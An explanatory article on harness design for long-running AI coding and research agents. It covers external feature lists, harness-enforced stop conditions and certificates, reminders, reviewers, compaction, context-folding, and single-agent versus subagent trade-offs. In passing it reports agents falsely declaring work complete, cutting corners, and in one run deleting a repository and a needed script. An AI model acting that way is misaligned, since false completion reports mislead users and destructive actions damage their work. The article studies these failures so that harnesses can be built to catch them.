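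If nobody knows which parts of a task depend on one another, the number of tokens needed to check them rises quickly with the number of parts. Eighty files make 3,160 pairs. If each file is 3,000 tokens long, giving every pair to its own subagent would take about 19 million tokens, and the subagents would still miss any problem that involves three files. A single agent that opened the files one at a time and kept them all in its context would process about 9.7 million tokens without caching. By the end, its context would contain every pair, although the agent might overlook some of the connections. Writing a short note about each changed function would take far fewer tokens than either approach, but the notes would cover only the dependencies that someone thought to write down.

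## Can one agent be made thorough without a team?

Developers can get much of the benefit of a team from one agent if ordinary software tracks the list of work and keeps the run going while items are open. This deals with early stopping. Reminders and shorter contexts help with forgotten instructions and missed details, though the newest models need less of this help. None of these measures ensures careful work on each item, and in the broadest test on coding tasks, a small team of one agent and one reviewer gave the best value.

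### A list kept outside the context

In November 2025 Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described two problems Claude Opus 4.5 had when building a copy of the claude.ai website over several sessions. The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that some features worked, and declare the job done.

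In Anthropic's fix, the first session turns the user's request into a file of more than 200 features. One entry, for example, is that a user can open a new chat, type a question and see a reply. Each entry includes steps for testing the feature and starts out marked as failing. Later sessions build one feature at a time and update a progress log, so a session that begins with an empty context can see how much work is left.

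The list helps an agent that has lost track of the remaining work, and it survives compaction because it is stored in a file. It does less for an agent that skimps on testing, since the agent that builds a feature also marks it as passing. The evidence is Anthropic's own experience building applications, which doesn't separate the effect of the list from the effects of the log or the one-feature rule.

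### Conditions for finishing

A stronger measure is to have the harness control when the agent stops. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a harness for scientific research that runs a check when the model stops calling tools. If the check finds a problem, the harness sends the problem to the model as a new turn and the run continues.

For the 80-file review, the check could return the names of any files the agent hasn't opened, but it has to block the agent from finishing until none are left. If the agent opened 11 files before each attempt to finish, the check would have to block it seven times to get through all 80. Blocking it only once would leave 58 unopened. The check also has to run without crashing. In the research harness, a crash is logged and the run continues without the check, which in a file review could let the agent finish early.

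Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a stricter version. The harness holds a list of everything the answer must contain, which the agent can't change, and a log of tool results. To finish, the agent has to submit a certificate that links each required item to entries in the log. A program then checks that:

- no required item is missing;
- the entries exist, succeeded and concern the right subject and dates;
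- recomputing the answer from those entries gives the same result.

Liu started 66 runs from a point where the work was incomplete. Forty of them ended too soon under an existing controller that relied on a critic's approval, and none did with certificates. But within a budget of four decisions and three extra tool calls, the agents with certificates properly finished only 31 of the 66 tasks, compared with 26 under the controller. Certificates added about 4,700 tokens and a quarter of a cent per run.

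A language model that read the full log was worse than a program at deciding when a run could end. It let 18 of the 66 incomplete runs end and kept 21 of 66 complete runs going. A program is therefore preferable where it can do the check, but the test used artificial questions about small sets of data, and the required items were known in advance.

Relying on the model's own signal can also fail when the model simply omits it. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compared two stopping rules by replaying 336 recorded runs. The number that ended correctly was 114 when the model's progress reports determined when to stop and 164 when the harness tracked progress itself. Under the first rule, only eight runs stopped prematurely because the model falsely reported completion, while another 62 ended because the model left out the expected progress marker and the harness closed the session.

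Asking the agent to do the same check is easier, but may not have the same effect. *Mingbird* (2026), which presents a harness for small open models, added an instruction to re-read the task, verify every required output and continue if anything was missing. Across 18 tasks, average scores fell slightly with two harnesses, rose slightly with a third and didn't change with a fourth. A test this small could miss a modest benefit, and small models may be worse than larger ones at following the instruction.

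### Instructions, reminders and reviewers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to check their work. They used seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the average change in the percentage of tasks solved for six of the designs:

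| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify, in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Reminder after each edit, as a system message | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| Reminder after each edit, as a user message | +5.4 | −0.3 |
| Refusal to accept the work, early enough to leave time for repairs | +6.0 | +6.2 |
| Separate reviewer that sees the task and the changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
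| Separate reviewer that also sees the agent's full record | +9.5 | +3.9 |

The instruction in the system prompt changed costs by less than 10%. Designs that rejected the finished work raised them by about 50 to 75%. Adding a reviewer, including the repairs that followed, raised them by 13 to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench. The reviewer started with a fresh context and could run its own tests, but couldn't change the work.

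These differences are uncertain. With three attempts per task, score steps of just over one point imply fewer than 30 tasks in each set. Qwen3.7-Plus did all the reviewing, so some of the gain may have come from adding a second model that misses different errors. The tests also measured whether the agent solved a problem, so they are weak evidence of how many items it would skip on a long list.

Checking can also do damage. In one Terminal-Bench run, an agent given the extra instruction deleted a repository to prepare for another test, and in doing so removed a script the task needed. It tried to rebuild what it had deleted but failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction.

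The gains from reminders give some support to Anchan and Sen's untested idea of repeating an instruction close to when the agent needs it. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents made a recognisable check after only 6 to 14% of editing turns before editing again or finishing, so reminders had plenty of room to help. For the user who wants tests after every fix, the harness could repeat that request after each edit or run the tests itself.

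A harness can also repeat the whole list of work to the agent. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compared a checklist repeated in every user message with one shown only in the latest message. The repeated version had higher success rates on all three models (55%, 59% and 36%, against 52%, 46% and 27%), but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the checklist appeared only in the latest message but with an added line naming the current step, success was lower than with the repeated checklist on Qwen3-235B (34% against 55%) but higher on Qwen3.6-35B (51% against 36%). These results suggest that developers need to test a reminder on the model they plan to use.

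Adding a reminder in a new message costs less than adding it at the start of the prompt. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, and changing the start of the prompt breaks the cache. A reminder at the end leaves the cache intact and is also closest to the work it concerns.

### Compaction and resets

Compaction lets the same agent continue from a summary. A reset clears the context and starts a fresh agent, which gets a structured handoff with the current state and next steps. In Anchan and Sen's model, a reset is equivalent to splitting the work among agents.

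Prithvi Rajasekaran's article for Anthropic, *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), reports that resets ended Claude Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety, which compaction alone had not done. According to Rajasekaran, compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate, so its anxiety about space can persist. However, resets add tokens and delay, and the next agent can work properly only if the handoff contains enough information. The article gives no rates for either method, and the harness with resets also had a list of features and built them one at a time.

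Later models made parts of this harness unnecessary. With Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran dropped the resets and let the agent run in one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also dropped the "sprints", in which the agent built one feature and had it graded before starting another, and the agent still worked coherently for more than two hours. An earlier attempt to simplify everything at once had produced worse results and made it hard to tell which parts mattered, so Rajasekaran switched to removing one part at a time.

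A planner and an evaluator stayed. The planner expanded the user's short request into a full specification, and was kept because the main agent built a less complete application without it. The evaluator now worked at the end of the build instead of after each sprint. Anthropic used this version to build a music production program in about four hours, for $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

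The parts that Rajasekaran removed mostly dealt with long contexts and the model's tendency to finish too quickly. The remaining parts dealt with building too little and leaving features unfinished, so better handling of long contexts evidently didn't stop all of the corner-cutting. This is one developer's experience with a few applications. Rajasekaran also found that the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably.

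A milder alternative to both methods is to delete old tool results, such as the text of files the agent has finished with, and keep its notes. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that this improved performance on an internal search test by 29%, or by 39% when the agent could also store notes in files. In a separate 100-turn test, it cut token use by 84%. The notes have to be good, though. After 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files of notes, including two near-duplicates, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten organised files and had won three gym badges.

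When to shorten the context also matters. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a harness that waits until the window is nearly full leaves outdated or wrong text in the agent's context for many steps, while one that compacts at fixed intervals can interrupt a subtask and delete information the agent still needs. Training may also improve the summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) rewarded a model for the results of its work before and after compaction. The trained model wrote more detailed summaries and did better on two coding tests with the same limit on context, but the gains did not consistently carry over to runs without compaction.

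### Folding away finished subtasks

Context-folding shortens the context at a more natural point, the end of each temporary branch, when the agent keeps only the branch's outcome. Sun and colleagues also compared it with an agent that summarised its history whenever its context filled up. With the same context limit and the same kind of reinforcement learning, the folding agent answered six more of the 150 research questions correctly and completed 56.4% of the software repairs, compared with 55.0% for the summarising agent.

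Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct results, lowered the share of research runs that the folding agent finished within its context limit from 81% to 74%, and the share of software repairs from 78% to 61%. Sun and colleagues then added penalties for filling the main context with heavy work, for straying from a branch's subtask and for failed tool calls. With these penalties, the agent finished 94% of the research runs and 96% of the repairs. Its main context also shrank to about 8,000 tokens on the research questions, although the agent processed more than 100,000 in total.

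Folding shortens long contexts and keeps the agent's overall plan in view. In one example, the agent used four branches to reduce 107,000 tokens of searching to 6,000. On tasks that combined 50 questions, it opened an average of 32.6 branches, although no training task had needed more than ten. But the agent still chooses which branches to open and when it has done enough, so keeping it from stopping early would also require a completion condition.

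### Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (22 October 2026) advised companies to merge many of their subagents back into one main agent with "skills", each a set of instructions for one kind of task. The agent's context starts with only a short description of each skill, and the agent opens the full instructions when it needs them. A customer-service agent can then handle refunds, deliveries and repairs without three subagents or one very long prompt.

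Anthropic bases this on comparisons across several companies' deployments. A single agent with skills often did better work than a team of subagents or one long prompt, and was often cheaper and faster. One company had a dozen specialist subagents behind a customer-facing agent, which slowed the service and made it hard to keep consistent. Anthropic suspects that many companies end up copying their organisation chart, with one subagent per department. It also says that newer models no longer need much of the routing and planning that these designs provide.

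It still recommends subagents in three cases:

- A single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, with fresh contexts that the system can discard afterwards.
- A single agent has trouble choosing the right tools, or its instructions conflict.

The advice comes from Anthropic, which sells the models, and is based on its own customers' deployments. Anthropic uses the words "frequently" and "often" without saying how large the advantage was or how many customers saw it. Most of the examples involve choosing the right specialist for a request, whereas a file review needs the same work done 80 times. Anthropic's second case covers that review if the user wants the files checked in parallel, so the advice is compatible with the company's promotion of dynamic workflows.

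### Independent comparisons

Independent tests support parts of this advice. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with skills can come close to a team's performance with significantly fewer tokens and less delay. But past a certain number of skills, the agent becomes much worse at choosing between them, especially when they are similar. Arranging the skills in a hierarchy reduced the problem. The difficulty of choosing among many skills fits Anthropic's third case for keeping subagents.

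In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a single agent wrote a report on a failed software test in about 40 seconds for about 7 US cents, while a team took about 130 seconds and cost about 15 cents. The single agent used more tokens in total, but most were cached and therefore cheap. Over 30 repetitions, it also produced larger groups of reports that agreed with one another.

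Single agents don't always use fewer tokens than teams, even before caching. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single agents averaged 121,000 tokens, compared with 63,000 for teams. But the two groups did different tasks, and one of the four single-agent categories averaged 244,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how many tokens either design would have used on the same work.

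The case for single agents predates skills. Graham Neubig made it in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, written for OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, when GPT-4o was still a leading model. He argues that a fixed team structure fails when the problem doesn't fit it. For instance, a verifier may need to find the faulty file when only another agent has the tool to do so. Teams also lose information in summaries and leave developers with more prompts and code to maintain.

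Neubig proposes using one strong model with general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web. Its instructions could combine all the specialists' prompts, as OpenHands did, or the harness could retrieve only the relevant ones, much as skills do. Neubig still favours teams when one agent has access to privileged information or when agents represent different people. He gives no measurements and doesn't discuss whether a single agent will finish a long list.

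In *Building an internal agent*, an engineer describes often thinking that a company's agent needed subagents but always finding a more natural alternative. The engineer eventually used subagents for workflows in which ordinary code calls language models, which also suits a list of files.

### Eighty files and one connected program

Suppose that a user wants a review of 80 independent files of 3,000 tokens each, with 1,000 tokens of instructions. A program holds the list in every arrangement and doesn't accept the review until the log shows that the agent has read every file in full. The table assumes one call per file and no caching, and leaves out what the models write except for the notes:

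| Arrangement | Largest context load (tokens) | Tokens processed in total |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that keeps every file | 241,000 | 9.8 million |
| One agent that replaces each finished file with a 200-token note | 19,800 | 952,000 |
| A fresh context for each file | 4,000 | 320,000 |

A fresh context for each file is the best default, because the files are independent and the program can run several reviews at once. The user could put some of the saved tokens toward a reviewer that reopens a sample of the files reported as clean. The second arrangement makes sense if the user also wants to find mistakes that recur across files, because the agent can compare its notes as it goes. Keeping every file in the context is harder to justify unless the agent needs to compare the files' exact text.

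If a user wants to redesign a program whose parts all depend on the same data format, one agent should make all the changes, since separate agents could make incompatible choices about that format. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes a similar rule at Cognition. Ten months after arguing against most multi-agent systems, Walden Yan reports success with designs in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. Swarms of agents that write in parallel still see little practical use.

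The writing agent could start by listing the behaviours the request requires, each with a test that initially fails. The harness would run the tests itself after each change and before accepting the work. Subagents could explore the existing code and report back without editing it, and a separate reviewer could examine the finished program. Compaction should be enough for a recent model to keep working, and the harness could reset the context if the model starts rushing.

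The list is harder to get right for this task than for the file review. A folder shows which 80 files exist, but someone has to work out everything the redesigned program must do. If the agent writes that list and leaves out a difficult feature, the harness will accept the program without it, so the user should check the list before the agent starts building.
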